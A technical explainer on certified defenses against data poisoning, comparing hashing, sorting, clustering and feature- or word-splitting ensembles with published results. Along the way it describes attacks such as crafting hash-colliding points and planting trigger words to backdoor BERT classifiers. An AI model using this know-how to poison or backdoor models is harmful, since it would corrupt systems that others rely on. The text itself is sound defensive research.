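Whether hashing or random sampling gives larger certificates depends partly on how one counts changes to the training set. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that hashing certifies over 46% of test images as correct against 10 poisoned points and about 34% against 20, compared with less than 40% and less than 25% for random sampling. These figures apply to an attacker who inserts points. An altered image counts as one change in Jia and colleagues' analysis of random sampling but as two under hashing, so hashing's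 figure for 10 altered images is 34%. Random sampling may therefore be no worse against alterations, and could be better. On MNIST the two methods are close. Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of the digits against 100 changes of any kind, while Wang and colleagues, using hashing with 1,200 partitions, certified 92.1% against 100 insertions or removals and 86.5% against 200.

With few models, hashing gives clearly stronger guarantees than the method of Jia and colleagues. Chen and colleagues trained 50 models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, giving each model a fiftieth of the data. With up to five changes to the training data, hashing guaranteed that 9,307 of 10,000 predictions would stay the same, and the other method guaranteed 6,633. Hashing counts an alteration to a training point as two changes, but it would still guarantee 8,671 predictions if all five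 changes were alterations.

Chen and colleagues also kept the 50 random samples fixed and calculated exactly what an attacker could do to them. With the same budget of five, no prediction was safe. Each picture belongs to one sample on average, but among 60,000 pictures about 30 would belong to six or more by chance. An attacker who knows the samples can pick five of those pictures and reach more than half of the models. Hashing into disjoint partitions prevents this because no point belongs to more than one partition.

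### Hash bagging

In plain hashing, the number of base models determines how much data each one gets. With 50 models, each gets a fiftieth of the data. A defender who wants 100 models with a fiftieth each has to use every point twice on average, and random sampling would use some points much more often than others. Chen and colleagues designed hash bagging to allow any combination of model count and data per model while limiting how many models are trained on each point.

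Let N be the number of training points, K the number of points wanted for each base model, and G the number of base models. One hash function divides the data into $\lfloor N/K \rfloor$ partitions. If that is fewer than G, the defender divides the same data again with a second hash function, then a third, until there are enough partitions.

For example, with six points and three base models that should get about three points each, the divisor is 6/3 = 2. The first hash function splits the six points into two groups, which go to the first two models. The second function also splits them into two groups, one of which goes to the third model. Each point therefore trains one or two models.

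Each hash function puts a point in only one partition, which limits the point's influence. Under each function, inserting or removing a point affects at most one model, and altering one affects at most two. If 100 models each get a fiftieth of the data, there are two hash functions, so an inserted point can affect two votes out of 100, the same share as one vote out of 50.

Chen and colleagues' certificate assumes that the attacker can choose the affected partition separately under each hash function. They show that the certificate is tight by constructing an attack from new points with the required hash values. An attacker who knows both functions could find such a point by trial and error. With 50 partitions per function, there are 2,500 combinations, so this would take about 2,500 tries.

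Using points more than once does not by itself improve the guarantee. When Chen and colleagues held the amount of data per model fixed and increased the number of models, the number of guaranteed predictions rose until each point was used exactly once, then declined slightly. At that peak, hash bagging is the same as plain hashing into disjoint partitions. In their tests, hash bagging was as accurate as training on random samples and gave far stronger guarantees. Finite aggregation, the method of overlapping partitions described earlier, does gain from reusing points, because its certificate accounts for how the models that share a point vote.

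The divisor depends on N, so an attacker can change it by inserting or removing points. In the example, removing one of the six points changes the divisor from $\lfloor 6/3 \rfloor = 2$ to $\lfloor 5/3 \rfloor = 1$. Each hash function then puts every point in a single partition, so all three models train on all five remaining points. The bound on influence fails because one removal has changed the training data of every model.

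This can also happen with realistic numbers. With 50,000 images and K set to 1,000, the divisor is 50, and removing one image lowers it to 49. Almost every image then gets a different remainder and moves to another partition. Chen and colleagues' proof treats the divisor as constant, which is correct if the defender fixes it before collecting the data. It is also correct if K is a fixed percentage of N, as in their experiments, because N/K then stays the same whatever the attacker does. If K is a fixed number of points, the formula as written is unsafe. A defender who uses plain hashing and sets k by a rule such as "one partition for every 1,000 points" makes the same mistake.

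### Sorting when only the labels are at risk

If the attacker can falsify labels but cannot change the images, the defender can sort the images before partitioning them. Levine and Feizi sort all the images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels, and assign them to the partitions in turn. Falsified labels can't change the order, so each one affects only one partition. The proof would fail if the attacker could also change the images. Sorting also keeps the partitions equal in size, to within one image.

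Hashing produces partitions of uneven size. If 60,000 images are assigned at random to 1,200 partitions, the average partition has 50 images, but a typical one has about 7 more or fewer. With 3,000 partitions, the average is 20 images and the typical deviation is about 4.5, or 22% of the average.

Uneven partitions raise the average error of the base models because additional data helps a small partition more than a large one. Suppose a base model has an error rate of 40% with 25 images, 30% with 50 and 25% with 75. Two models with 50 images each average 30%. If the same 100 images are split 25 and 75, the average is 32.5%. By Jensen's inequality, when error falls more and more slowly as partitions grow, the average error over partitions of different sizes is at least the error at their average size.

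Levine and Feizi tested the two rules with everything else unchanged. Both versions used the same features, learned from the unlabeled images, and ignored the label when assigning images. The table includes the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of about 39,000 photographs of road signs. The median certificate is the number of falsified labels at which the ensemble is still guaranteed to classify half of the test images correctly.

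| Data set | Partitions | Images per partition | Median certificate, hashing | Median certificate, sorting | Base model accuracy, hashing | Base model accuracy, sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 460 | 485 | 78.64% | 80.77% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 606 | 645 | 55.04% | 57.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 124 | 124 | 86.34% | 86.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 387 | 392 | 75.35% | 75.83% |
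| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 174 | 176 | 83.07% | 83.60% |

Sorting never lowered the median certificate, and it made the base models more accurate in eight of nine experiments. But it raised the certificate substantially only on MNIST, by 5% to 6%. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, the gain was five labels on a certificate of almost 400. The ensemble's accuracy hardly changed in any experiment.

Partition size does not fully explain these results. The MNIST ensemble with 1,200 partitions and the CIFAR-10 ensemble with 1,000 both had 50 images per partition, yet sorting improved the average base model by 2.13 percentage points on MNIST and only 0.48 on CIFAR-10. Perhaps sorting also gives each partition a better mix of digits. Images next to each other in the sorted list have ink in similar places, and they are assigned in turn to different base models.

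The case for sorting is strongest when partitions are tiny. Levine and Feizi put each of the 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7 in its own partition, so each base model had a single label. They first grouped the images into two clusters without using the labels. A base model gives a test image the label of its own training image if the two are in the same cluster, and the opposite label if they are not. The ensemble was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 falsified labels, or 45.8% of the training set. Hashing the images at random into the same number of partitions would have left about 37% of the partitions empty.

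The choice between hashing and sorting hardly matters when there are few partitions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who also sort the images, divided MNIST into only 12 partitions and obtained a median certificate of 356 falsified labels by analyzing the base models as well as their votes. Hashing would have given each partition about 5,000 images, with a typical deviation of less than 2%.

If the same photograph appears twice with different labels, sorting the two copies separately could send them to different partitions. Levine and Feizi describe a version of the rule that treats them as one image with a set of labels, so that any changes to those labels count as a single falsified label. Their data sets contain no repeats. For the traffic signs, they sorted the original photographs because resizing might make two different ones identical.

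Sorting fails if the attacker can change the items being sorted. An all-black image comes first, so inserting one moves all the existing images into the next partition. A certificate for 392 falsified labels therefore does not cover even one such insertion.

A hash that ignores the label would withstand such an insertion, but using it would mean giving up five labels out of 392. In these experiments, the defender already had to trust the images, because the base models shared features learned from all of them, so sorting added no risk. If each base model learns its features from its own partition, hashing the image without its label is the better choice, because the same certificate then covers inserted and removed images as well as falsified labels.

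## Grouping similar points with clustering or a learned rule

A content hash such as MD5 usually sends two almost identical photographs to different partitions. A defender can instead send similar points to the same partition. Rules that do this usually start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or document so that similar items have similar numbers.

Clustering divides the embeddings into groups of neighbors and assigns each group to its own partition. The best-known method, k-means, searches for k centers that minimize the total squared distance between the points and their nearest centers. Locality-sensitive hashing uses hash functions that tend to give nearby points the same value. A trained assigner is a model, such as a topic classifier, that outputs the partition number.

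All these rules keep each training point whole, so each base model trains on only some of the photographs, but on all of each one. A separate method, which has a different certificate, gives every base model part of every photograph.

### Keeping a similarity rule valid

Clustering data that the attacker can change breaks the proof, because one inserted point can change several partitions. Suppose k-means divides the numbers 0, 1, 9 and 10 into two clusters. The best division is {0, 1} and {9, 10}, with a total squared distance of 1. If the attacker inserts 100, the best division becomes {0, 1, 9, 10} and {100}, with a total of 82, compared with about 5,461 for {0, 1} and {9, 10, 100}. Both partitions have changed. With more clusters, one point can change more partitions. If the points lie evenly along a line and one center moves to a distant outlier, all the other centers shift to cover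 the gap.

The proof holds only if the defender fixes the centers before looking at any data the attacker may have tampered with. If the centers are fixed at 0.5 and 9.5, the number 100 joins 9 and 10, and the other partition doesn't change. In Gosch and colleagues' general theorem, the data used to find the centers belongs to the trusted set R, and h(R, o) returns the index of the center nearest to the object o.

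The embedding must also be fixed. A common embedding for text, tf-idf, counts the words in a document and gives less weight to words that occur in many documents. If the defender calculates these weights from the whole training set, inserting one document slightly changes the embeddings of the others, which may move a document near the border between two clusters from one to the other.

Some language model developers already use a rule that is close to valid, because clustering a whole web corpus would take a lot of compute. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) fitted the tf-idf weights and cluster centers on 384,000 of a corpus's 393 million documents, then sent each document to its nearest center. If those 384,000 documents were trusted, the assignment would meet the condition. They forced the clusters to be equal in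 size only while finding the centers. A size limit during assignment would have broken the proof, as the balanced partitions described earlier do. Without the balancing step, models trained on 32 clusters did consistently worse, but with 8 clusters there was little difference.

Locality-sensitive hashing can do without trusted training data if the embedding is already fixed. One version draws random planes through the origin of the embedding space and records which side of each plane a point is on. Six planes give $2^6 = 64$ partitions. A random plane separates two embeddings at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so the chance that they share a partition is

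$$\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^6$$

With six random planes through the origin, the chance that two points land in the same partition is 84% for near-copies 5 degrees apart and 1.6% for points at right angles. The defender draws the planes once, without looking at the data, so inserting a point cannot move any other point to a different partition. The partitions may be very uneven, since real embeddings tend to crowd together in some directions.

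A trained assigner is valid if the defender trains it on trusted data and then keeps it fixed. The proof holds even if the assigner makes mistakes or the attacker knows how to fool it. A pretrained embedding model does not weaken the certificate either if it only assigns points, but base models that learn from its features can inherit its backdoors.

### Near-copies of one poisoned point

The main argument for grouping is that poisoned points often resemble one another. Suppose an attacker inserts 25 slightly different copies of one poisoned photograph into a training set split into 50 partitions. Under a content hash, the copies reach about 20 partitions on average, or 25 if the attacker chooses copies that hash to different partitions. A similarity rule may put all 25 in one partition, where they can change only one model's vote.

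There is some evidence that poison separates from clean data. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) divides a training set into subsets that "generalize only to themselves", meaning that training on one does not improve a model's performance on the others. In tests on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset, removing the subsets identified as poisoned cut the attack's success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2% on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on the traffic signs.

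That defense has no certificate, and it could not serve as an assignment rule because it clusters the possibly poisoned data. A defender could run it inside each partition after a content hash has assigned the points, as long as it always gives the same result on the same data. The certificate would remain valid because the defense would be part of training that partition's base model. Locality-sensitive hashing would suit this arrangement because it tends to put near-copies in the same partition, and a filter that looks for near-copies can find only those in its own partition.

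Grouping near-copies into one cluster does not make the certificate larger. A certificate of 9 that counts points covers nine inserted points wherever they land, so 25 copies exceed it even if they all fall into one cluster. The defender could instead count clusters and say that the prediction survives unlimited tampering within any nine of them. Partitioning by a content hash gives the same guarantee for any nine partitions, but that guarantee offers little reassurance because anyone who knows the hash can put each inserted point in a different partition.

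Counting clusters would help only if the attacker could be kept out of most of them, which is hard when the attacker writes the content. To plant a backdoor in a language model, the attacker can put the same trigger phrase into a recipe, a football report and a court ruling. If the rule uses tf-idf, the attacker can move a document into a cluster by adding enough words typical of that cluster. An attribute that the attacker cannot set, such as the account that supplied the document, is a better basis for the count.

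Scattering poison can even help the defender when one poisoned point is not enough to change a base model's vote, the case Mohgaonkar and colleagues analyze. Suppose each of 50 base models changes its vote only after five labels in its partition are false. Then 25 falsified labels change no votes if they land in 25 different partitions, and one vote if they all land in the same cluster. Neither outcome overturns a clear majority. To overturn the earlier vote of 31 to 12 to 7, the attacker would need to change ten models' votes, which takes 50 well-placed labels under either rule.

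The same may be true of the backdoor that Souly and colleagues could not plant with only 100 documents. If a content hash scattered 250 documents over 50 partitions, each base model would get about five, probably too few to have any effect. A model trained on all 250, because a similarity rule had put them in one cluster, would probably learn the backdoor. This comparison is rough because base models trained on a fiftieth of the data might be easier to poison.

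### Concentrating changes in machine unlearning

Grouping has a clearer benefit when the changes to the training data are not malicious. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents SISA, a method for removing a person's data from a trained model with less computation. SISA also trains separate models on disjoint partitions, called shards, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. When someone asks for their data to be erased, only the model trained on the shard containing it needs retraining.

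If some people are much more likely than others to ask for their data to be erased, it helps to put their data in the same few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a set of about 600,000 pictures of house-number digits, with an invented company operating in three countries. The smallest country supplied 10% of the data, and its users were ten times as likely to request erasure as those in the largest country, which supplied 77%. They sorted the points by probability of erasure and filled each shard until its expected number of requests reached a limit, which produced 19 shards. By these figures, about nine shards would hold the smallest country's data, each with about a tenth as many pictures as a shard from the largest country.

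On average, models had to be retrained on fewer points than with uniform shards, but accuracy was 94.4% instead of 95.7%. The uneven shard sizes probably explain much of the loss, since a model trained on few pictures has the same vote as one trained on many. The experiment does not show how putting similar pictures together affects accuracy, because the rule grouped pictures only by their probability of erasure.

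The rule would not be valid against poisoning. A poisoning attacker acts before the data is divided, and each shard closes once it is full, so one inserted point can push later points into other shards. This does not matter for unlearning, because the company divides the data once and a later deletion leaves every other point where it is.

### What grouping costs in votes

Grouping makes the base models disagree even when nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose nine base models classify inputs into three equally common classes, and the defender splits each class's training data among three separate partitions. Each base model is trained on only one class and always votes for it, so every input gets three votes for each class. The tie-breaking rule always picks the class with the smallest index, so the ensemble is right on one third of the inputs, and its certificate is 0.

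If each partition held a mixture of classes, the models might cast 8 votes for the correct class, 1 for another and 0 for the third. The vote margin would be 7, or 6 if the runner-up wins ties, and the certificate would be 3 either way.

When the rule assigns points by their labels, inserting points cannot change the ensemble's answer, because no partition can receive a point with a different label. The ensemble is therefore more stable than its certificate of 0 suggests, although it is useless as a classifier. Clustering the images can produce almost the same division without this protection. A cat photograph that the attacker has labeled "dog" would join the cat partition and could change the vote of the model trained on it.

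Milder grouping can also shrink the certificate, even if it makes some base models better. Suppose 50 spam filters vote on messages about five topics, and each topic has ten filters trained only on it. A filter is right 90% of the time on its own topic and 60% of the time on the others. A typical message gets 9 correct votes from its own topic's filters and 24 from the other 40, so the vote is 33 to 17. The certificate is 8 if ties go to the original winner. If filters trained on a mixture of topics are right 76% of the time, the typical vote is 38 to 12 and the certificate is 13.

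To match this, the grouped filters would have to be right 72.5% of the time on topics they had never seen. The result of an equal vote depends on the average accuracy of all the base models on a given input, and that input is outside most of the models' specialties.

The defender could restrict the vote to the ten filters for the message's own topic. This may well improve accuracy, and the proof still holds if the rule that selects the voters is fixed or trusted. But the other 40 filters then add nothing to the guarantee for that message. With ten voters, the guarantee can never cover more than five changes, and with a vote of 9 to 1 it covers at most four.

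Grouping also confines useful information to fewer models. If 25 genuine documents describe a rare disease, a content hash spreads them over about 20 of 50 base models, while a similarity rule may give them all to one. That model might learn the subject well, but the 49 models trained without those documents could still outvote it, just as they would outvote a poisoned model.

### Language models trained on clusters of text

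Research on language models offers some support for grouping. Gururangan and colleagues made several copies of OPT, a pretrained language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each copy further on its own cluster of documents. Their ensembles predicted text better than a single model given the same total amount of training. At the largest training budget, 168 billion tokens, 16 clusters worked best. When they assigned documents to clusters at random, the ensemble did worse than the single model, and the gap grew with the number of clusters.

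More recent work supports this. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, trained small language models on separate clusters, mainly to study training without backpropagation, the usual way of calculating how to adjust a network. In a side experiment that did use backpropagation, clustering by meaning gave better results than either using random disjoint parts or letting every model sample from the whole corpus.

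In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) used 16 clusters and picked one model for each input. Compared with ordinary training, this improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by an average of 9.33% on five specialized kinds of text, including legal documents and computer code. Scores on general question-answering tests rose by 1.5% to 2%.

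The certificate relies on every model having an equal vote, and none of these systems works that way. Gururangan and colleagues weight each model by how close its cluster center is to the text so far, so a model with a nearby center can dominate the prediction. They found that every model did best on its own cluster. Models trained on clusters with everyday vocabulary did fairly well on other text, but those trained on text about websites or phone apps tended to do badly on every other cluster. In an equal vote, such models would mostly add errors.

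Choosing models by topic allows at best a small certificate, because few models contribute to each prediction. When Seto and colleagues send an input to a single model, poisoning that model's cluster is enough to change the answer. Chaubard and colleagues trained up to 256 models but average the predictions of at most four for any input. Even if those four voted instead and all agreed, the certificate could be at most 2.

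The clustered models also depend on shared training. In Seto and colleagues' experiments with 1.3-billion-parameter models, training each model from scratch on its own cluster worked much worse than training one model on everything. Of a budget of 720 billion tokens, they used 340 billion to train a common model, which they then copied for each cluster. A certificate for the clusters would have to treat nearly half of the training as trusted, because poison in the common model would reach every copy.

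In a small experiment, Seto and colleagues trained tiny models to memorize two phone books of 80,000 invented entries each. When the training budget was limited and the books shared at most half their entries, a single model could not memorize everything, and it was best to train one model on both books for 20% to 40% of the budget and then split. Splitting did not help when the books were identical. The benefit came from each model knowing numbers that the other did not, and an equal vote would waste that knowledge.

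The random clusters are the more relevant comparison for a certified defense, because a content hash also divides documents without regard to meaning. Gururangan and colleagues' results suggest that hashing a language model's training data into many partitions would noticeably reduce its quality. Clustering avoids this loss only by no longer giving each model an equal vote.

### Making the partitions alike

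Published certified defenses seem to rarely group training points by similarity. Levine and Feizi, Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rezaei and colleagues all use a hash to assign points to partitions when the attacker can insert points. The few other designs that consider the partitions' contents mostly try to make the partitions more alike.

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to make partitions similar. If each partition is a large enough independent random sample from the same source as the full training set, standard learning theory can bound the error of each base model. A content hash breaks this condition by sending identical copies of an example to the same partition. The paper's rule therefore hashes each example together with its occurrence number, so the first, second and third copies can go to different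 partitions.

The proof still holds under this rule, even though a copy's number depends on how many other copies there are, because identical copies are interchangeable. If there are three and the attacker deletes any one of them, the partitions that received the first and second still have a copy, and only the partition that received the third changes, so the spread remains 1. However, the rule gives up the accidental protection that a content hash offers against exact copies, since 25 of them can now reach up to 25 partitions.

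The closest thing to a learned rule in a certified defense comes from federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. *FLCert* (2022) divides the clients into groups by hashing their user IDs, trains a model with each group and combines the models' predictions by vote. If the clients have different kinds of data, hashing can by chance produce a group with very little data from some class.

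*CARVY-FL* (2026) replaces the hash with anticlustering, which puts dissimilar clients in the same group so that the groups resemble one another. It compares this rule with *FLCert*'s hash and with clustering on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using 100 clients and between 1 and 100 groups. Both the diversity of clients within each group and the number of groups significantly affected certified accuracy. This fits the voting examples above, where mixed training data brings the base models closer to agreement.

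Anticlustering compares all the clients with one another, so the attacker must not be able to influence the information used to form the groups. The usual proof applies if clients turn malicious only after the groups are final. But if they can misreport their data beforehand, one false report could change many groups, and a certificate based on the number of malicious clients would not cover that.

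Balancing individual training points exactly has the same problem. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) first hashes the points into parts, then builds each model's training set by drawing evenly from every part. These sets are disjoint, equal in size and well mixed. This may well make attacks harder in practice, but making the sets exactly equal requires counting the points, so the simple certificate does not apply.

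If an attacker can falsify only labels, the defender can balance the partitions without losing the guarantee. The images are trusted, so the defender can cluster all of them and deal out each cluster's members to the partitions in turn. Every partition then gets a share of every kind of image, and a falsified label still changes only one vote. Levine and Feizi's sorting rule is a cruder version of this, since it sends neighbors in the sorted list to different partitions. Clustering first might improve on sorting for data like MNIST, where sorting clearly helped, but it may add little on CIFAR-10, where sorting made almost no difference.

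## Splitting features or words instead of training examples

The rules so far assign each whole training example to one base model. A defender can instead train every base model on every example but give each model only some of each example's features, such as a few pixels of every photograph. Hammoudeh and Lowd developed this method, which they called feature partition aggregation, in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) and presented it at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2024.

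Suppose a weather service wants to predict rain from three sensors.

| Day | Humidity | Pressure | Wind | Rain next day (label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 91% | 996 hPa | 30 km/h | yes |
| Tuesday | 85% | 1,002 hPa | 25 km/h | yes |
| Wednesday | 40% | 1,025 hPa | 10 km/h | no |

If the service splits the rows among three base models, one model trains on Monday, one on Tuesday and one on Wednesday. If it splits the columns, one model trains on the humidity readings from all three days, one on the pressure readings and one on the wind readings, and all three get the labels. An attacker who controls the humidity sensor can falsify a reading in every row, which can change all three models if the rows are split but only one if the columns are split. But if someone submits a false record for Tuesday, every model trained on a column gets a false reading.

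### Feature partition aggregation

The method changes both training and prediction.

1. The defender divides the features into k groups that do not overlap.
2. The defender trains one base model on each group, using that group's columns from every row and all the labels.
3. Given a new input, each base model looks only at the features in its own group and casts one vote.

The certificate is again half the vote margin, rounded down, but it now counts features. With the earlier vote of 31 to 12 to 7, it covers nine features. If $A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of features the attacker has altered anywhere in the training data, and $A_{\text{test}}$ is the set altered in the new input, the prediction stays the same as long as

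$$|A_{\text{train}} \cup A_{\text{test}}| \;\leq\; \rho$$

If the attacker falsifies the humidity reading in every row and in the new input, the humidity model may vote for anything. The other models don't use humidity in training or prediction, so their votes stay the same. One altered feature therefore changes at most one vote, however many rows it is altered in, and the rest of the proof is the same as for rows. A feature altered in both the training data and the input counts only once, because both changes affect the same model.

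Splitting by rows gives no such protection for the input, because every base model sees all of it.

On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41% of test images against changes to any 25 pixels. They point out that this covers 1.25 million altered pixels, since the attacker may change those 25 in all 50,000 training images. But the 25 positions must be the same in every image, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who changes one pixel in each of 26 images, at a different position each time.

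The guarantee also assumes that the attacker cannot falsify labels or insert or remove rows, since any of these would change the training data of every base model. Some data preparation steps can also invalidate the guarantee. If the weather service calculates a dew point from humidity and temperature and adds it as a column, a false humidity reading alters two features, which may belong to different models. Deleting rows that look anomalous is also unsafe, because one false reading could remove a row from every model's training data. Rescaling each column by its average over all the rows is safe when the defender splits features, but not when the defender splits rows.

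### Assigning features to base models

The defender can safely assign columns to the base models in turn, unlike training examples, because the defender chooses the table's columns and their order. This makes the groups nearly equal in size.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared several ways of dividing an image. Random assignment gives each base model an equal number of pixels from random positions. Strided assignment numbers the pixels row by row and assigns them to the models in turn, which spaces each model's pixels evenly across the image. Giving each model a contiguous block did much worse than random assignment. Neighboring pixels carry mostly the same information, and many of the blocks contained no pixels from the center of the image, where the object usually is.

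Strided assignment worked best on images. With 25 base models on CIFAR-10, it certified 53.0% of test images against 8 altered pixels, compared with 42.5% for random assignment. On MNIST the figures were 66.4% and 57.5%. The advantage shrank as the number of models grew and each received fewer pixels.

Some numbers of models can work poorly because of the image's width. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so with 32 models, each would get only a single vertical line of pixels. Multiples of 32 cause similar problems. Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 27.8% of test images against 26 altered pixels with 160 models, compared with 33.5% with 115 models and 35.6% with 250.

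Strided assignment had no consistent advantage on tables of measurements, whose columns have no natural order. Overlapping groups, modeled on the finite aggregation method described earlier, helped a little but required many more models. With random assignment on CIFAR-10, replacing 25 models with 1,000 trained on overlapping groups raised certified accuracy against changes to 8 pixels from 42.5% to 45.8%. This was still well below the accuracy of 25 models with strided assignment.

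Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest choosing the assignment by testing it on validation data, which they say need not be clean. Using unclean data may be fine for accuracy, but if an attacker could tamper with that data, choosing the assignment this way would invalidate the certificate, just as choosing a hash key based on the training data would.

### Accuracy and certificates in the experiments

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two image data sets and two tabular ones. One tabular data set, with about 3 million rows, is for predicting temperatures, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C. The other is for predicting house prices in Ames, Iowa, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 15%. For each data set, the following table shows the ensemble with the largest median certificate, measured in number of altered features.

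| Data set | Features | Base models | Accuracy of one model with all features | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 115 | 95.4% | 62.4% | 13 |
| MNIST | 784 | 60 | 99.6% | 87.2% | 12 |
| Weather | 128 | 21 | 92.6% | 76.1% | 4 |
| Ames | 352 | 21 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 3 |

The loss of accuracy is large, though each CIFAR-10 model uses only eight or nine pixels of each image. A defender can give up some of the guarantee to regain accuracy. With 25 models, the CIFAR-10 ensemble was about 79% accurate and its median certificate was 8.

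The image results use the run-off vote of Rezaei and colleagues, in which every base model chooses between the two leading classes in a second round. Without the run-off, the best median certificates were 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST.

The main alternative to splitting features is randomized ablation, which hides most of an input's features at random, classifies what is left, and repeats this up to 100,000 times before taking a vote. It protects only against changes to the input, and its guarantee is probabilistic. Despite this weaker guarantee, its median certificates were smaller than those from splitting features, at 10 pixels on both image data sets and one feature on both tabular data sets. It also took 5.4 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 prediction, compared with about 7 milliseconds for the 115 models. Training those models took about 17 hours on a desktop computer, roughly ten times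 as long as training the model for randomized ablation.

### Covering falsified labels

Every base model trains on all the labels, so one falsified label could change every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe two fixes but did not test either experimentally.

The simpler option splits the rows as well as the columns. The humidity model would train only on humidity readings from its share of the days, so a falsified label would reach only one model. But this leaves most of the data unused. It also adds no protection against altered features, because the certificate already allows the attacker to alter a feature in every row.

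The other way splits only the labels. The humidity model is trained on the humidity readings from every day but the labels for only its share of the days, using semi-supervised learning, which uses both labeled and unlabeled examples. In both versions, the prediction is safe as long as the total number of altered features and falsified labels is at most $\rho$. A certificate of 9 would cover, for example, four compromised sensors and five false labels.

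Both guarantees, as stated, have a gap because they let the rule that assigns rows or labels to models depend on a row's features and label, which the attacker can change. If the defender hashes the whole row, an attacker who falsifies the humidity reading in every row can move every label to a different model. The defender can avoid this by assigning labels by row number, which is safe because the guarantee already assumes that the attacker cannot insert, remove or reorder rows.

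### Hashing words into groups

A feature in a table always appears in the same column, but a word can appear anywhere in a text. If the defender split texts by word position, a trigger word that came third in one text and tenth in another could reach several models. Feature partition aggregation has the same problem with images when the attacker puts a small trigger patch in a different place in each one.

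*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the words of each training text among k groups. It applies MD5 to each word and uses the remainder after dividing the hash by k to choose the group, so every occurrence of a word, in any text, goes to the same group. Each base model trains on its own group's words from every text, together with the text's label. The defender splits a new text in the same way before the models vote.

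Suppose an attacker adds the nonsense word "tq" to hundreds of film reviews and labels them all positive. A defense with three groups might divide the words of "the plot is not bad tq" as follows.

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| 1 | bad, the |
| 2 | plot, tq |
| 3 | is, not |

Only the second model receives "tq", in training or in a new review, so the trigger can change only one vote. The defender calculates the certificate as before, but it counts distinct trigger words, no matter how many training texts contain them. With seven groups, the certificate can cover at most three words.

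The method also sorts the words in each group into a fixed order, so rearranging a text doesn't change any of its groups. This protects against triggers that rely on word order.

Pei and colleagues tested the method with copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, as the base models. They used film reviews (SST-2), toxic and normal posts (HSOL), and news articles on four topics (AG's News). The table shows certified accuracy against a one-word trigger when the attacker poisons 1% or 10% of the training texts.

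| Data set | Splitting words, 1% | Splitting texts, 1% | Splitting words, 10% | Splitting texts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 39.0% | 0% | 36.2% | 0% |
| HSOL | 62.3% | 12.4% | 60.1% | 0% |
| AG's News | 75.9% | 0% | 75.0% | 0% |

Splitting by whole texts did badly because its certificate counts the texts an attacker changes. In HSOL, 1% of the training set is about 58 texts, so certifying against that many changes would take at least 116 partitions, each with only about 50 texts. However, a guarantee covering 58 texts would hold even if the attacker rewrote them completely, while the guarantee for words covers only a single added word.

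The figures for splitting words also depend on an assumption about labels. Pei and colleagues changed the labels of randomly chosen training texts to the attacker's target class, then certified that adding the trigger would make no further difference. The certificate does not limit the harm from the false labels, which every base model is trained on. An attacker who chose the texts carefully could probably do more damage than one who chose them at random. On HSOL with seven groups, accuracy without the trigger was 76% when 10% of the texts were relabeled and 39% when 30% were.

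Some attackers avoid false labels by adding the trigger only to texts already in the target class. The certificate fully covers this attack. On HSOL with seven groups, certified accuracy was 64% against one trigger word, 40% against two and 15% against three.

These last figures count the predictions that are guaranteed to withstand the same trigger, an idea that also underlies the collective robustness of Chen and colleagues. A trigger affects the same groups in every text, so Pei and colleagues could check every combination of groups and report the worst result. With seven groups and three trigger words, there are only 35 combinations. Certifying each text separately would have given 11% instead of 15%.

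### Word order and lost context

In the example above, no base model gets both "not" and "bad", so the model with "bad" may well classify the review as negative. Sorting can lose the meaning even when both words are in the same group. The problem gets worse with more groups, because each model gets fewer words. SST-2 reviews average 19 words, so with seven groups each model gets fewer than three on average.

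Pei and colleagues also built a version that keeps more context but has no certificate. It looks for words that might be triggers, divides only those among the models, and gives all the other words to every model in their original order. Each model also reads new texts in full. Trained on clean film reviews, this version was 89.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary BERT classifier and 80.7% for a classifier that ignored word order. Pei and colleagues take this as evidence that their method captures relations between words, but the 89.3% figure is for the version without a certificate.

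On HSOL, reading new texts in full and keeping the words in order raised accuracy from 81% to 91% and reduced the success rate of an attack that used a whole sentence as its trigger from 78% to 10%. That sentence had five words, which is more than a defense with seven groups can certify.

Attackers can also use triggers that have no fixed words, such as a particular writing style. An attack that rewrote texts in a chosen style succeeded 68% of the time on SST-2 against the version with more context, compared with 77% against an undefended model. This rewriting usually changes many different words across the training set, so a certificate for a few trigger words does not cover it.

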